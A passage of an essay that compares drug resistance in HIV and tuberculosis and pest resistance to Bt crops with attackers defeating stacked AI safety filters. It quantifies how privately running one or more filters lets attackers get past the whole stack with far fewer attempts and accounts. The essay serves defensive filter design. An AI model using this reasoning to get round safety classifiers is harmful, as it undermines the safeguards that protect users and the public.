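| Double-drug compartment | Both | Those resistant to both |

The double-drug compartment makes up most of the body, and treatment fails when a virus resistant to both drugs establishes itself there.

In the sanctuary, a resistant virus reproduces slightly less than an ordinary one, by a fraction *s*. If *µ* is the mutation rate, about *µ*/*s* of the viruses there resist a given drug, and about (*µ*/*s*)² resist both drugs. In the main simulations *µ* was 0.00001 and *s* was 0.05, so these shares were about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 25 million.

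Treatment can fail directly, when one of the rare doubly resistant viruses reaches the double-drug compartment. It can also fail in steps. A virus that resists one drug first reaches the single-drug compartment, where ordinary viruses can't grow. It multiplies there without competition, and its descendants have plenty of time to acquire the second mutation.

If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the single-drug and double-drug compartments, the stepwise route becomes the more important one over a long treatment when

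*N*₁/*N*₂ > *µ*/*s*.

With the values above, the stepwise route is as fast as the direct one when the single-drug compartment is 1/5,000 the size of the double-drug compartment, and about 25 times as fast when it is 1/200 the size. Over shorter treatments, the single-drug compartment has to be larger because the virus needs time for both steps.

The model contains no recombination, so this advantage doesn't depend on exchange, unlike the one in Park and colleagues' model. A lone attacker might benefit in the same way.

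When two drugs each act alone in one compartment, the virus usually becomes resistant first to the drug with the larger compartment. If that compartment is ten times the size of the other, this order is about ten times as likely as the reverse. Broad coverage can therefore make a drug more vulnerable if its partner reaches fewer places.

A drug that reaches further shrinks the sanctuary, which leaves fewer viruses in the body, but it may also create a place where it is the only drug present. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues recommend eliminating sanctuaries completely if possible, and otherwise avoiding single-drug compartments, even if this leaves a small region without any drug.

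The model shows only that single-drug compartments could explain stepwise resistance. Missed doses may also explain it, because some drugs last longer than others and can leave a patient with only one drug in their blood for a while. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* compared the two explanations. Single-drug compartments could reproduce resistance that keeps appearing after years of treatment, which missed doses could not, but neither explanation accounted for all the data.

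Evidence from tuberculosis is partly different. *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes a study by Dheda and colleagues of patients whose treatment for resistant tuberculosis had failed. Only a minority of infected sites in their lungs had effective levels of just one drug. Higher resistance was associated with low levels of several drugs at once. Similarly, a stack of filters may fail if every filter is too weak, even if attackers never face one alone.

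### Filters that attackers can meet alone

These biologists don't discuss AI, but their results suggest that a developer should ask where else each filter is used. An attacker can practise on a filter separately if anyone can download it, or if it is the only filter around another product. That product may be too weak to give dangerous answers, just as an infection confined to a single-drug compartment isn't life-threatening in the model, but an attacker can still use it to learn how to pass the filter.

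The invented stack of three filters shows how much this could matter. As before, 1 in 1,000 variants passes each filter, the filters' decisions are unrelated, and the service hides which one blocked an attempt. Here the attacker can run some of the filters privately and sends only variants that pass those. The last column assumes the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests.

| Filters the attacker can run privately | Attempts on the real service | Accounts needed |
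|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 billion | about 50 million |
| One | about 1 million | about 50,000 |
| Two | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

These numbers stay the same even if an edit that gets a request past one filter usually makes it fail another that it had passed. The attacker then has to check more variants privately, but the company never sees those checks and so can't ban anyone for them. With one filter available, the attacker would need at most about a billion private checks. Practising on another product is riskier, because its operator can still notice the blocked requests.

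Input filters are probably the easiest to study this way, because the attacker needs only the text of a request. To practise on an output filter, the attacker also needs answers like those the guarded model would give.

Attackers may be able to practice on a similar filter, as the fall armyworm did on Cry1F. If a company trains a new filter on the same data as a public one, attackers could therefore get a head start by practicing on the public filter, even if the new one isn't released.

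The Australian example suggests replacing a beaten filter everywhere at once instead of leaving the old version on some products. The experience with Vip3Aa suggests that a new filter added to two beaten ones should count as one filter, not three. If a low-risk product needs a filter, using one that isn't in the main stack would give attackers less practice against that stack.

### How attackers differ from insects and viruses

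Attackers can reason, unlike insects and viruses. A moth population adapts to a one-toxin plant only if some moths happen to feed on it, while an attacker can look for the product with the fewest filters. A virus also depends on a chance mutation in a sanctuary, whereas an attacker can write new variants of an attack without sending them. Exposing a single filter may therefore help attackers more than a one-toxin crop helps insects.

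Defenders also differ in how quickly they can redesign their defences. Carrière and colleagues estimate that a new insect-killing crop takes about 12 years to develop in the United States, so pests face the same toxins for many generations. AI developers can retrain a filter far more quickly. Pests have overcome Bt crops in at least 31 cases, according to Tabashnik and Carrière, so deliberate design does not guarantee protection against adaptation, but this evidence comes from defences that change slowly.

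Farmers also plant refuges to slow resistance. These are areas of non-Bt plants where ordinary insects survive and mate with the few resistant ones. If resistance requires two copies of a gene, the offspring usually die on the Bt crop. Refuges have no equivalent that would work against attackers, because attackers don't lose a working jailbreak by mixing with people who don't have one.

Resistance can also have a fitness cost, as it does in the HIV model. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* links such costs to slower resistance in the field, although they are small or absent in some pests. Attackers can save a piece of an attack without any disadvantage, so they don't need a place where partial solutions can survive. They need access to a single filter only to find out which pieces work. The closest equivalent to a fitness cost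 is the loss of model capability that some jailbreaks cause, and the automated attack on Anthropic's exchange classifier mostly avoided that loss.
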